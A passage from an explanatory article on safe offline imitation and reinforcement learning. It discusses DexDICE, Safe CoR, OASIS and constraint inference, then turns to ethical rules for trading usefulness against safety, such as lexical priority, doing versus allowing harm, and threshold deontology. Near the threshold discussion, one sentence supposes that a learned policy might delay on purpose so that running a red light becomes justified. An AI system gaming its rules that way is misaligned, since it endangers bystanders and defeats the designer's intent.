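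Matching can reduce slow driving by giving the safe driver less weight, but this works only if the learner estimates the safe driver's probability of driving fast as exactly zero. In that case, the policy with $\alpha=0.1$ drives at medium speed 83% of the time, nearly as often as under the support constraint. If the learner estimates 0.001 instead, the policy with $\alpha=0.1$ drives fast 47% of the time. Equal weights would hold fast driving to 6%, but the policy would drive slowly more often. A support constraint can avoid this trade-off by treating 0.001 as zero.

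Seo and colleagues compared the two objectives on an 11-by-11 grid, which is small enough to solve exactly, with unsafe zones between the start and the goal. They averaged the results over 50 random layouts. As the safe demonstrator became less effective, the matching policy lost return, even with the best value of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 100. The support-constrained policy kept a high return and a low cost throughout. The researchers chose the settings for both objectives using the true return and cost, which a designer with only recordings doesn't have.

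### How DexDICE estimates the support

On real roads, no two recordings contain exactly the same state and action, so a learner can't simply look up whether a safe driver has done something before. DexDICE estimates the answer in five steps:

1. Like UNIQ and SafeDICE, it uses a classifier to estimate a ratio of frequencies for each pair, here between the safe demonstrations and the unlabelled data. A classifier output of 0.8, for example, means a ratio of $0.8/0.2=4$.
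2. It sets a threshold on this ratio so that less than a fraction $\kappa$ of the pairs in the safe demonstrations fall below it. Any pair at or above the threshold counts as permitted. In the simulated experiments, $\kappa$ is 0.01.
3. It trains a second classifier in the same way to get the ratio $r_P$ for the high-return demonstrations.
4. It learns a value $\nu$ for each state and a number $\lambda$ that rewards staying inside the permitted region. Together these give each recorded pair a weight.
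5. It clones the unlabelled data with those weights.

The weight of a pair that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$w(s,a)=\exp\bigl(\log r_P(s,a)+\lambda\,\mathbb{I}[\text{permitted}]+\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s)-1\bigr) .$$

The values $\nu$ account for what happens after an action, because an action that is harmless in itself can lead to a state where every useful action is forbidden. Such an action should lose weight. The number $\lambda$ acts as a multiplier. When $\lambda$ is 5, its starting value in a later robot trial, a permitted pair counts about 148 times as much as an otherwise identical forbidden pair. In the three-speed example, this would leave fast driving with a probability of 1%.

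SafeDICE also compares labelled demonstrations with a mixture, but it requires the unsafe share of the mixture to be known. DexDICE works without that share because a threshold depends only on the ranking of the pairs, which the share doesn't change.

The choice of $\kappa$ can change which actions are permitted. If the unlabelled drivers choose slow, medium and fast with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the safe driver's ratios are 1.8, 0.33 and 0. With $\kappa$ at 0.01, the threshold is 0.33, which permits medium speed. With $\kappa$ at 0.2, the threshold rises to 1.8, which forbids medium speed, so the policy always drives slowly.

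A stricter threshold therefore first removes the safe driver's rare moments of faster driving, although they are the main reason for using a support constraint. A slow driver who reaches normal speed for two seconds of a ten-minute trip does so in 0.3% of the steps, so even the default threshold of 1% could discard them.

### What the zero-violation theorem covers

Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ideal policy never enters the unsafe region, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The main conditions are these:

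- Every pair in the safe demonstrator's support really is safe.
- The classifier's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair, and an ideal classifier would give the well-covered safe pairs a score above $2\varepsilon$.
- The $n$ safe pairs that set the threshold are independent draws.
- $\kappa$ is larger than $\kappa_0+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the share of safe behaviour that even an ideal classifier would score low.
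- The policy takes only actions that the threshold permits.

If the conditions hold, an ideal classifier gives every unsafe pair a score of zero, so the trained one gives it at most $\varepsilon$. The condition on $\kappa$ puts the threshold above $\varepsilon$, so no unsafe pair passes the threshold.

The benchmark experiments don't meet these conditions. Their "safe" demonstrations are trajectories with a total cost below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so they can contain dozens of steps that violate safety. Successive steps in a trajectory are also far from independent.

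The default $\kappa$ of 0.01 is also too small. Ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps each provide 10,000 safe pairs, so the square-root term for 95% confidence is 0.0136, which exceeds 0.01 before adding $\kappa_0$. With the default, the theorem could hold with at most 73% confidence.

The last condition fails because DexDICE's trained policy draws its actions from a bell curve, which gives every possible action some probability, including forbidden ones. On six tasks, 3% to 38% of the policy's steps fell outside the estimated support, with an average of 14.88%. The average cost on these tasks was still less than half the limit, so most of those steps can't have been dangerous.

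Seo and colleagues also tried correcting each action before the policy carried it out, by adjusting it until the safety classifier's ratio reached the threshold. This cut the share of steps outside the support to 0.88%. The average return fell from 0.650 to 0.623, and the average cost fell from 0.450 to 0.357. The correction can't eliminate steps outside the support, because some states may have no permitted action.

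### Results in simulation

For the main experiments, Seo and colleagues relabelled DSRL. They counted a trajectory as high-return if its return exceeded that of 90% of the safe trajectories, regardless of its cost. Each learner received ten randomly chosen safe trajectories, ten randomly chosen high-return ones and the whole dataset without labels.

The table lists normalised return, cost, and the number of tasks on which the policy met the limit. DemoDICE-S clones the safe demonstrations with new weights, while DemoDICE-U and DexDICE clone the whole dataset.

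| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Within limit (of 21) | Bullet-Safety-Gym | Within limit (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of high-return demonstrations | 0.46 / 1.99 | 3 | 0.57 / 1.47 | 1 |
| Clone of permitted steps only | 0.13 / 1.44 | 7 | 0.44 / 0.98 | 4 |
| DemoDICE-S | 0.27 / 0.68 | 18 | 0.46 / 1.02 | 5 |
| DemoDICE-U | 0.47 / 1.84 | 10 | 0.63 / 1.41 | 2 |
| DexDICE | 0.37 / 0.71 | 17 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 7 |

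On Safety-Gymnasium, DemoDICE-S met the limit on one more task than DexDICE, but DexDICE's return was more than a third higher. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, DexDICE did better than DemoDICE-S on all three measures. It also had a slightly higher return than the policy cloned from the high-return demonstrations, and less than half the cost. TraC, using rewards and costs estimated by the same classifiers, had about half of DexDICE's return on Safety-Gymnasium and met the limit on 14 tasks.

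These results favour the support constraint, but they don't isolate its effect. DemoDICE-S can only copy steps from ten safe trajectories, so it also stays inside the safe data. Part of its lower return may come from having so little to copy. DemoDICE-U has the same data as DexDICE, but both versions of DemoDICE used a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1. As the three-speed example shows, a weight that small gives little protection when the estimates are slightly wrong. A larger weight might have lowered the cost, but the benchmark results don't show how it would have affected the return.

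On Safety-Gymnasium, cloning only the permitted steps gave a low return and a cost over the limit. This filter classifies each step separately, without using the states that follow. DexDICE probably did better partly because it uses values for later states, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

Three of the four Safety-Gymnasium tasks that DexDICE failed were circling tasks, where an agent earns more by moving along a circle that runs partly outside the safe area. On one of them, a different $\kappa$ lowered the cost from 1.30 to 0.93, but Seo and colleagues found that setting by checking the true cost afterwards, which a designer can't do before deployment. On another, the best setting they tried still left the cost at about twice the limit.

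### A trial with a real robot

Seo and colleagues also tested the method on a four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. One person recorded 114 runs with a joystick. Ten were deliberately aggressive and ten deliberately cautious, and the other 94 had no label. A violation was any moment when the robot came within 0.65 metres of an obstacle, measured from its laser scanners. They ran each method ten times.

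| Method | Reached the goal | Time to goal | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of safe demonstrations | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| Clone of permitted steps only | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |

The clone of the safe demonstrations was slow and unsafe. A clone trained on only ten cautious runs can drift into positions that the operator never recorded, where the caution in the recordings does not help. DexDICE took less than half as long and had no violations.

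The comparison with DemoDICE-U is much closer. It failed twice, both times because it took such a cautious detour that it ran out of time, which fits the argument that matching the demonstrations also copies their slowness. But ten runs are too few to reliably distinguish a method that always succeeds from one that succeeds 80% of the time. Even ten runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

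The researchers also screened the trained policies in a simulator before running them on the robot, and they set $\kappa$ to 0.2 instead of 0.01. The trial shows that DexDICE can work with human recordings in one room with one layout. It provides little evidence about settings where nobody can build a simulator first.

### Where the permitted region can go wrong

DexDICE needs enough safe demonstrations to find the edge of the permitted region. In further experiments on six tasks, Seo and colleagues varied the number of safe demonstrations from 2 to 20, and DexDICE struggled only when it had two.

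The method also needs some overlap between the actions of the safe and high-return demonstrators. If the safe driver in the example had never driven at medium speed, the only permitted speed would be slow, and the high-return driver's skill would be useless. If the two drivers had no action in common, the KL divergence would be infinite for every permitted policy and the problem would have no solution. In the same six tasks, DexDICE kept its return and stayed safe as the overlap shrank, until only about 5% of the high-return demonstrations were safe.

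The main benchmark is fairly favourable in this respect, because Seo and colleagues defined "high-return" in a way that includes a tenth of all the safe trajectories. A random draw of ten safe trajectories therefore has a 65% chance of including at least one high-return trajectory. A designer whose safe drivers all drive very slowly would have less useful data.

Seo and colleagues came closer to testing that case by raising the threshold for "high-return" above the best return of any safe trajectory, so that no trajectory was both safe and high-return. On six tasks, DexDICE's average return hardly changed, but it exceeded the cost limit on two, whereas it had met the limit on all six with the usual threshold. The method relies on the many individual steps that trajectories can share even when they differ as a whole.

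Actions that were safe only by luck are a more serious problem. Suppose a careful driver waits behind a lorry on a blind bend 98% of the time and overtakes 2% of the time, and has never met an oncoming car. A high-return driver overtakes there 80% of the time. Both actions are in the careful driver's support, so the support-constrained policy also overtakes 80% of the time. A policy that matched both drivers equally would overtake 22% of the time. Ignoring frequency lets the learner avoid copying the careful driver's slowness, but it also discards information about which actions are risky.

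Raising $\kappa$ would remove the rare overtakes, but it would also remove rare moments of safe, brisk driving, because the classifier cannot tell the two apart. Seo and colleagues replaced some safe demonstrations with unsafe ones on a circling task, and DexDICE tolerated moderate amounts. That experiment used 200 safe demonstrations, and the unsafe replacements had a recorded cost above the limit. It doesn't show what happens when careful demonstrators take risks that do not appear in the recordings.

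The constraint also doesn't prevent harm that builds up from permitted actions. In the earlier example, safe drivers change lanes twice per trip and weaving drivers change lanes 12 times. Every lane change is permitted, so a support-constrained policy that copies the weaving drivers also changes lanes 12 times. Matching both groups equally would give about five changes per trip. The designer can add recent lane changes to the state, as before, or limit the total separately.

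This may also explain some of the benchmark failures. A "safe" trajectory with a total cost of 30 includes steps where the agent touches a hazard, and those steps become permitted. A policy that repeats them more often than the safe demonstrators did can exceed the cost limit without leaving the permitted region.

The opposite error is to forbid something only because no safe driver tried it. The safe driver in the example never drove fast, perhaps because it was dangerous or perhaps because the driver was never in a hurry. DexDICE forbids fast driving in either case. This is a sensible default where mistakes kill people, but the resulting slowness comes from missing data, not from a safety requirement.

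The designer can remedy this fairly easily. Frequency doesn't matter as long as the behaviour makes up more than a fraction $\kappa$ of the safe data, so a few recordings of a careful driver going faster on a clear road can be enough to permit it. Keeping the two sets of demonstrations apart also helps when rules change. Seo and colleagues point out that after a change in a speed limit, for example, only the safe demonstrations need new labels or recordings.

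### Two experts and a learner that can practise

A learner that can practise, and that receives rewards and costs as it does so, can use the same two kinds of demonstration in a looser way. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Safe CoR*, combine a "reward expert", which ignores safety, with a "safe expert", which puts safety first. At each step, the method measures how far the current state is from the states of each expert. With distances $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_S$, and the setting used in the experiments, the score is

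$$\text{CoR}=\frac{(1+\Delta_R/3)^{-2}}{(1+\Delta_R/3)^{-2}+(1+\Delta_S/3)^{-2}} .$$

A state at distance 1 from the reward expert and 3 from the safe expert scores 0.69, and a state equally far from both scores 0.5. The method adds 0.1 times the score to the reward and 0.01 times the score to the cost. Behaving like the reward expert therefore brings more reward but also uses up more of the cost allowance.

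In a task where a simulated point must reach goals, with a cost limit of 25, a standard algorithm earned a reward of 17.5 at a cost of 24.5. Training it to also imitate only the reward expert raised the cost to 31.2, and training it to also imitate only the safe expert raised it to 26.3, with almost no change in reward. Using both experts through the score gave a reward of 19.3 and a cost of 21.7.

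When policies trained in a simulator were run on a real wheeled robot, the score's effect depended on the underlying algorithm. With one algorithm, the score nearly doubled the reward and cut the cost from 36.2 to 12.6. With another, it halved the cost to 58.1, which was still more than twice the limit. A third algorithm was already safe, and its results barely changed.

This score doesn't mark out a permitted region, because each distance is an average over all of an expert's states. A state in the middle of them looks close even if the expert never went there. If a safe driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the closest position on average is the obstacle. The method depends on the true cost signal to correct such errors during training. In the point task, the learner still committed about 24,600 violations during training, down from 33,100 without the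 score.

### Reshaping the recordings

Another group of methods keeps the learning algorithm and changes the data. Yao and colleagues first tried giving more weight to trajectories with high reward and low cost. This worked when the data covered all kinds of behaviour, but not when nearly all the high-reward trajectories were unsafe, because weighting can't add missing examples.

Their method, OASIS, trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step, to generate new short sequences of states with a requested return and cost. Other models fill in the actions between the states and estimate the reward and cost of each step. A standard safe algorithm then learns from the generated data. In effect, OASIS can combine the fast part of one trip with the careful part of another.

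On six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with "tempting" data, the standard algorithm had an average normalised reward of 0.78 and a cost of 3.2 when trained on the original recordings. When trained on data from OASIS, it had a reward of 0.55 and a cost of 0.53, and it met the cost limit on every task. The loss of reward varied between tasks, and on one where a drone must fly fast within limits, the reward fell from 0.76 to 0.13. OASIS also needs a reward and a cost for every recorded step, and the costs of its new sequences are only estimates.

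Relabelling is a lighter way to reshape data for models that take a target return and cost as input. *GAS* (2026) labels each step with the return and cost of the rest of the trip, and also with those of many shorter stretches that begin at that step. A minute at normal speed in the middle of a slow trip is then labelled with a high return and no cost. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that picks a target return above what the recordings achieve, finds the closest safe trajectory among the best available, and adds a copy of it labelled with the new target. A model trained on these copies should respond to a target it cannot reach with the best safe behaviour in the recordings.

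### Inferring the rules from people who follow them

Another approach, inverse constraint learning, infers the cost function from the safe demonstrations and then learns a policy subject to it. For example, if a driver who wants to arrive quickly never takes a shortcut, some rule probably forbids it. This inference usually requires knowing the rewards, because they show which opportunities the driver passed up.

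ICSDICE, an offline method of this kind, assumes that the safe demonstrators earned as much reward as the rules allowed. That assumption fails if they drove more slowly than the rules required. The method treats a pair as risky if a policy with a higher return would visit it more often. In the three-speed example, the high-return driver chooses medium speed 35% of the time and the safe driver only 10%, so the method would treat medium speed as prohibited along with fast, even though the safe driver demonstrated it without harm.

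In Seo and colleagues' tests, ICSDICE was, by contrast, too permissive. It had a higher average return than SafeDICE and DexDICE but broke the cost limit on 22 of 38 tasks. Many cost functions can explain the same safe behaviour, and a learner that picks one that is too lenient will allow unsafe behaviour.

Researchers are still looking for ways to narrow down the choice of cost function. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses Q-learning, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses the case where there are no unsafe examples. DexDICE avoids having to choose a cost function, but it handles the same uncertainty by forbidding whatever the safe demonstrators did not do.

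## How much usefulness may be given up for safety

Almost every method described so far gives up some return to lower the cost. PREFINE, for example, gave up about a quarter of the reward. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the designer weighs usefulness against safety, which no algorithm can infer from the recordings. Designers have three main rules for weighing them, and each has close counterparts in moral philosophy and medical ethics.

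### Three rules for ranking the four trips

A weighted sum scores each trip by its return minus a weight $\lambda$ times its cost:

$$S(\tau)=R(\tau)-\lambda\,C(\tau) .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the number of points of return that the designer would give up to avoid one unit of cost. The quick safe trip scores 90 and the slow trip scores 35 for any $\lambda$, because neither has a cost. The red-light trip scores $100-6\lambda$, so it beats the quick safe trip when $\lambda$ is below $10/6$, or about 1.67, and the slow trip when $\lambda$ is below $65/6$, or about 10.8.

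Whether a weight is safe can depend on which trips were recorded. At a weight of 5, the quick safe trip beats the red-light trip by 90 to 70, but the red-light trip still ranks above the slow one. The learner will therefore pick the red-light trip if nobody recorded a quick safe one. The same is true for any weight between 1.67 and 10.8.

Under a cost limit, the learner rules out whatever exceeds the limit and picks the highest return from what remains. A limit of 1 on every trip rules out the red-light trip, so the learner picks the slow trip if there is no quick safe one. But the limit usually applies to the average cost. A policy can then run the light on one trip in six, take the slow trip on the other five, and have an average cost of exactly 1. Its average return is 45.8 instead of 35, so a learner that maximises return will run the light as often as the limit allows.

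Strict priority compares costs first and uses return only to break ties. It is also called lexicographic priority because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Of the four trips, the three safe ones tie at a cost of 0, and the quick one among them ranks first because it has the highest return.

| Rule | Choice from all four trips | Choice without the quick safe trip |
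|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=1$ | Red-light trip | Red-light trip |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=5$ | Quick safe trip | Red-light trip |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda=15$ | Quick safe trip | Slow trip |
| Average cost limit of 1 | Quick safe trip, with the red-light trip one time in six | Slow trip, with the red-light trip one time in six |
| Strict priority | Quick safe trip | Slow trip |

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that rank any number of objectives in strict order of priority. One family of these algorithms learns a separate value for each objective. In every state, it keeps the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest reward value. Skalse and colleagues argue that this suits designers who want a policy to be as safe as possible but don't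 know how safe it can be. A cost limit of 1 can't be met if the safest possible policy has a cost of 3, and it is looser than necessary if a policy could do the task at no cost.

### How training adjusts the weight

Many algorithms for cost limits use a weighted sum internally and let training find the weight. This is Lagrangian training, which solves

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C]-\kappa\bigr) .$$

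The algorithm improves the policy for the current weight, compares the policy's expected cost with the limit $\kappa$, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-\kappa)\bigr) ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the recordings contain only the red-light, slow and parked trips, the limit is 1 and the step size is 1. At a weight of 0, the red-light trip scores highest. Its cost is 5 over the limit, so the weight rises by 5 at each update. At a weight of 10 it still beats the slow trip by 40 to 35, but at 15 its score drops to 10 and the slow trip scores highest. The slow trip's cost is 1 under the limit, so the weight then falls by 1 at each update until it is back at 10 and the red-light trip scores highest again.

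From then on, one in every six updates produces a policy that always runs the light, and the other five produce policies that never do. The average cost is exactly 1, but no single policy has that cost, and a designer who stops training at the wrong moment gets one with a cost of 6. Smaller steps and gradual changes to the policy reduce these swings.

In this example the weight oscillates around 10.8, the point where the red-light and slow trips score the same. If the data included the quick safe trip, the weight would oscillate around 1.67. Each figure is the return the policy would gain if the designer raised the limit by one unit. A high weight therefore suggests that the safe behaviour in the data is poor, and better safe demonstrations would lower it.

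With a limit of zero, the weight can rise but never fall, because costs can't be negative. It keeps rising as long as the policy has any cost, which pushes the policy towards strict priority. The policy-gradient algorithms of Skalse and colleagues reach strict priority more directly. They first lower the cost as far as they can, then raise the return while keeping the cost at the level reached, within a small tolerance.

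All of this relies on knowing the policy's expected cost, which an offline learner has to estimate. If its estimates are half the true cost, the weight stops rising while the true cost is still twice the limit. Hoang and colleagues blame such errors for constrained policies that are too cautious or too aggressive, so their method, SIM, sorts whole trajectories instead.

### Strict priority and very small risks

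On a real road, every trip has some risk. Suppose the quick safe trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a cost of 1,000. Its expected cost is 0.001 and the parked car's is 0, so the parked car ranks higher under strict priority. Raising the quick trip's return from 90 to 90 million would make no difference, because the rule compares returns only when expected costs are equal.

An experiment by Skalse and colleagues may show an agent giving up all reward for a slight gain in safety. The agent had to cross a large grid to a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and at each step it had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. The safest algorithm, a lexicographic one, earned no reward, probably because the random moves made the way to the goal slightly risky and it was safest to stay away. Two other lexicographic algorithms, which were less strict in practice, were about as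 safe as two of the methods with cost constraints and earned more reward than they did.

Giving safety strict priority doesn't guarantee it either. In a simulated junction with dense traffic, every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still improved their reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but it is a poor result for a car, which arrives more often and crashes just as much. If the designer had set a cost limit, they would at least have seen that the policy did not meet it.

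In philosophy, small risks are a known problem for moral rules without exceptions. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) starts from the common view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. Many people who hold this view would also drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. If lives have strict priority over headaches, the drive is wrong because it has a tiny chance of killing somebody.

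Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways to apply a strict priority when outcomes are uncertain, and finds fault with each. If any chance of a violation rules out an action, almost everything is forbidden. If an action is ruled out only when a violation is certain, the priority almost never applies, since hardly anything is certain. The third way is to set a threshold, so that benefits can justify an action only when the probability of a violation is below it.

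Risks add up, which is a problem for a threshold. Suppose a designer accepts any trip with less than one chance in a million of a death, and each trip has a chance of 0.9 in a million. Each trip is acceptable on its own, but two trips together have a chance of 1.8 in a million, which exceeds the threshold. Over a million trips, the chance of at least one death is about 59%. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts, which are practically certain to punish some innocent people under any usable standard of proof, even if every conviction meets that standard.

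Both a cost limit on each trip and the tolerance in lexicographic learning have this weakness. Skalse and colleagues prove that a tolerance of $\tau$ at each decision can add up to a loss of $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in the safety objective. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 can lead to a loss of one unit, equal to the whole limit in the example.

Smith considers Chad Lee-Stronach's proposal in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) to disregard risks below a cut-off, but warns that the result can depend on how one describes the outcomes. If a huge pile of painkillers contains ten poisoned pills, the chance of handing over some poisoned pill may be above the cut-off while the chance of handing over any particular one is below it. Someone who treats each poisoned pill as a separate outcome can then ignore all ten. Smith instead proposes disregarding harms that would be abnormal,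 whatever their probability. This might distinguish a freak accident on a lawful trip from a collision after running a red light, but a learner that only counts frequencies has no measure of what is abnormal.

A designer can avoid the worst of this by setting a yearly limit for the whole fleet and deriving the limit per trip from it. The designer then has to state how many injuries a year are acceptable, which is uncomfortable, but a limit per trip implies such a number anyway.

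### Doing harm and failing to help

None of these rules explains why a unit of cost should count for more than a unit of return. One answer is that injuring people is worse than failing to help them.

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares two choices between one life and five. The driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track where it will kill five people or onto one where it will kill one. A judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by having an innocent person executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one person, but are appalled by the execution. Foot argues that the driver will injure somebody whatever happens, and so should injure as few people as possible. The judge would injure one person to aid others, and Foot holds that the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid.

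On this view, the driver who runs a red light endangers other people to benefit a passenger, while the slow driver only withholds some of the benefit. Foot still thought that letting one's relatives starve could be as bad as poisoning them, and she left open whether a large enough good could justify an injury.

The later debate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys, began with a challenge from James Rachels. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels argued that if Jones is as bad as Smith, then killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all of them.

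Warren Quinn's reply is more useful to a designer. He took the distinction to be about how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is when it is unjustified. The police need less reason than a neighbour does to enter a home, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in. Similarly, injuring a pedestrian can require far more justification than delaying a passenger, even if some delays turn out just as badly.

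Quinn also defended the higher bar by arguing that if others may injure a person whenever they gain more than that person loses, the person's body is in effect common property. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that people need some protected rights, not that they need rights against injury in particular. Fiona Woollard tried to answer this objection by arguing that our bodies and belongings are ours only if we are protected both from harm that others impose on them and from constant demands to use them for other people's good.

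Under Woollard's argument, a machine's operator has less freedom to withhold help than a private person does. A passer-by may have a right to keep out of other people's troubles, but a taxi company that has accepted a passenger, or a hospital that has admitted a patient, has already undertaken to help and can't use that right to excuse a useless service.

Keeping still can also count as doing harm rather than merely allowing it. Jonathan Bennett, who denied that doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it, imagined someone who wakes up sitting on another person's chest and suffocates them by not moving, when any movement would let them breathe. Most people would call that killing. A designer therefore can't assume that a machine does no harm whenever it stops.

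### Non-maleficence and beneficence

Medical ethics calls the duty not to harm non-maleficence and the duty to benefit beneficence. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress treated them as separate principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes them as saying that people have duties not to injure others that are "more stringent than our duties to benefit others".

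According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* (2021), no principle in Beauchamp and Childress's system always wins, and people have to balance conflicting principles case by case. A more stringent principle can therefore still be outweighed. In the terms used here, Beauchamp and Childress support giving harm a heavy weight but reject a lexicographic rule, under which avoiding harm would always come first.

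*Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* defends giving non-maleficence priority with the example of a patient who has minor pain and asks for a massive dose of morphine, which the doctor must refuse. The example is weak evidence for a strict rule, because a doctor who weighed the dose's great harm against its small benefit would also refuse. Surgery is a harder test, because every operation injures the patient, so a surgeon who put avoiding injury before everything else could never operate.

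Sources also disagree about whether harm from doing nothing falls under beneficence or non-maleficence. A table of the four principles in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* puts preventing and removing harm under beneficence, so a doctor who leaves an infection untreated breaks a duty less stringent than non-maleficence. *Revisiting bioethics in the Indian context* discusses harm by omission under non-maleficence, along with harm by action. A designer who borrows the maxim "do no harm" has to decide whether it covers omissions, because the two readings lead to different cost functions.

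### When a constraint gives way

Deontology is the family of moral theories in which some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. Threshold deontology is a middle position between banning such acts without exception and simply weighing outcomes. It forbids them until the consequences of not doing them become dire enough. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a threshold view might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand.

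The threshold can be fixed or can rise with the seriousness of the violation. Suppose a designer allows a dangerous trip only if it gains at least 50 points over the best safe one. The red-light trip gains only 10 points over the quick safe trip, so the designer forbids it when the quick trip is available. If the slow trip is the best safe option, the red-light trip gains 65 points and the designer allows it. A fixed threshold would also allow a trip with a cost of 60 for the same 65-point gain. That seems wrong, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for more serious violations.

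If the required gain is 10 points per unit of cost, the red-light trip must gain 60 points, which it does compared with the slow trip. But this rule is equivalent to a weighted sum with $\lambda=10$, because a gain of more than $10C$ over the safe trip means that $R-10C$ is higher than the safe trip's return. The encyclopedia reports a similar worry, that a sliding threshold may amount to weighing consequences and giving extra weight to the agent's own wrongdoing.

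Philosophers who defend thresholds usually set them at the level of catastrophe. No passenger's convenience comes close to that, so for ordinary trips the rule works like an absolute ban. For a designer, this suggests a firm limit in normal service and a separate, explicit rule for emergencies.

The usual objection to thresholds is that any figure looks arbitrary, since nobody can say why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not 900. Another is that thresholds have strange implications when the stakes are just below them. If the stakes are one life short, it may seem permissible to put one more person in danger so that the rule no longer applies and everyone can be saved. A learner could exploit a threshold in a similar way. If a long enough delay justifies running a red light, a policy that gets more reward by running it may learn to delay on purpose first.

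### A difference in kind or in degree

TraC and SIM put dangerous trips and slow ones into the same class of bad examples. There are good reasons to think the two failures differ in kind and not only in severity, which weakens the case for grouping them.

The passenger gets the extra 10 points from the red-light trip, but the danger falls on people on the crossing, who were never asked. When the car is slow, the loss falls on the passenger, who can take a different car next time. *Gain-of-Function Research*, which discusses experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, describes the same conflict. Even if the overall benefits outweigh the risks, imposing those risks on people without their explicit consent compromises their autonomy.

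Lack of consent can't fully explain the difference, though, because the quick safe trip also imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it. A right against all risk would rule out driving altogether. One reply is that road users accept the ordinary risks of lawful driving because they impose the same risks on others and benefit from doing so. This reply is much less persuasive for a child on the pavement than for other drivers.

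Another reason to give up some usefulness for safety is that some harms are irreversible. A company can refund a late passenger and release a faster policy next month, but it cannot undo a death its car has caused. A designer who is unsure how much each harm matters should therefore lean towards preventing the irreversible one. One objection is that delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance when the passenger is on the way to hospital.

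The case for a difference in degree rests partly on how small delays add up. If a fleet makes a million trips and each takes ten minutes longer than necessary, its passengers lose about 19 years in total. It seems odd to take up other people's time without limit to prevent one minor injury.

Someone who believes in a difference in kind can reply that a million people lose ten minutes each and nobody loses the full 19 years. Taken to its conclusion, this argument also implies that five deaths are no worse than one, which few deontologists accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A more moderate version lets losses of similar seriousness add up but denies that any number of trivial ones can outweigh a death. This is the same view as the one about headaches, and it still has to allow for people who drive to the pharmacy.

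The argument from inaction is harder to answer. If a slow or stationary machine leaves somebody injured, the machine's caution does not make the injury any less bad for them. Those who hold that injury differs in kind from inconvenience can accept this without giving up their position. An injury that follows from inaction is still an injury and not just lost reward, even if allowing it may take less justification than causing it.

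### Putting the injuries of inaction into the cost

A designer should therefore record an injury as a cost whether the system caused it or failed to prevent it when preventing it was the system's job. Suppose the passenger on the four trips is having a heart attack, and the designer assigns a cost to the expected harm from late treatment.

| Trip | Return | Cost of dangerous driving | Cost of delay | Total cost |
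|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and safe | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick, through a red light | 100 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Slow and safe | 35 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Parked throughout | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With delay included in the cost, the slow trip exceeds the limit of 1. That makes it an unsafe demonstration rather than a safe one with low reward, and a learner has the same reason to avoid it as any other unsafe demonstration. Leaving delay out of the cost would do more damage in some methods than in others. DexDICE, for instance, would treat driving slowly with a dying passenger as permitted behaviour.

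If nobody recorded the quick safe trip, no recorded trip meets the limit. Strict priority, which looked like the most cautious rule, then picks the trip that runs the red light, because that trip has the lowest total cost once the designer counts the danger of going slowly. A weighted sum picks the same trip with any weight.

The dispute about doing and allowing harm affects how the two costs should be weighted. Someone who agrees with Foot or Quinn will want harm that the car causes to count for more than harm it fails to prevent. If the designer multiplies the cost of dangerous driving by $w$, strict priority compares $6w$ with 8. It favours the red-light trip when $w$ is below 1.33 and the slow trip when $w$ is above that. Rachels would set $w$ at 1, and most doctors and philosophers who believe in the distinction would set it higher. Keeping the two costs in separate columns lets people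 see and argue about the choice of $w$.

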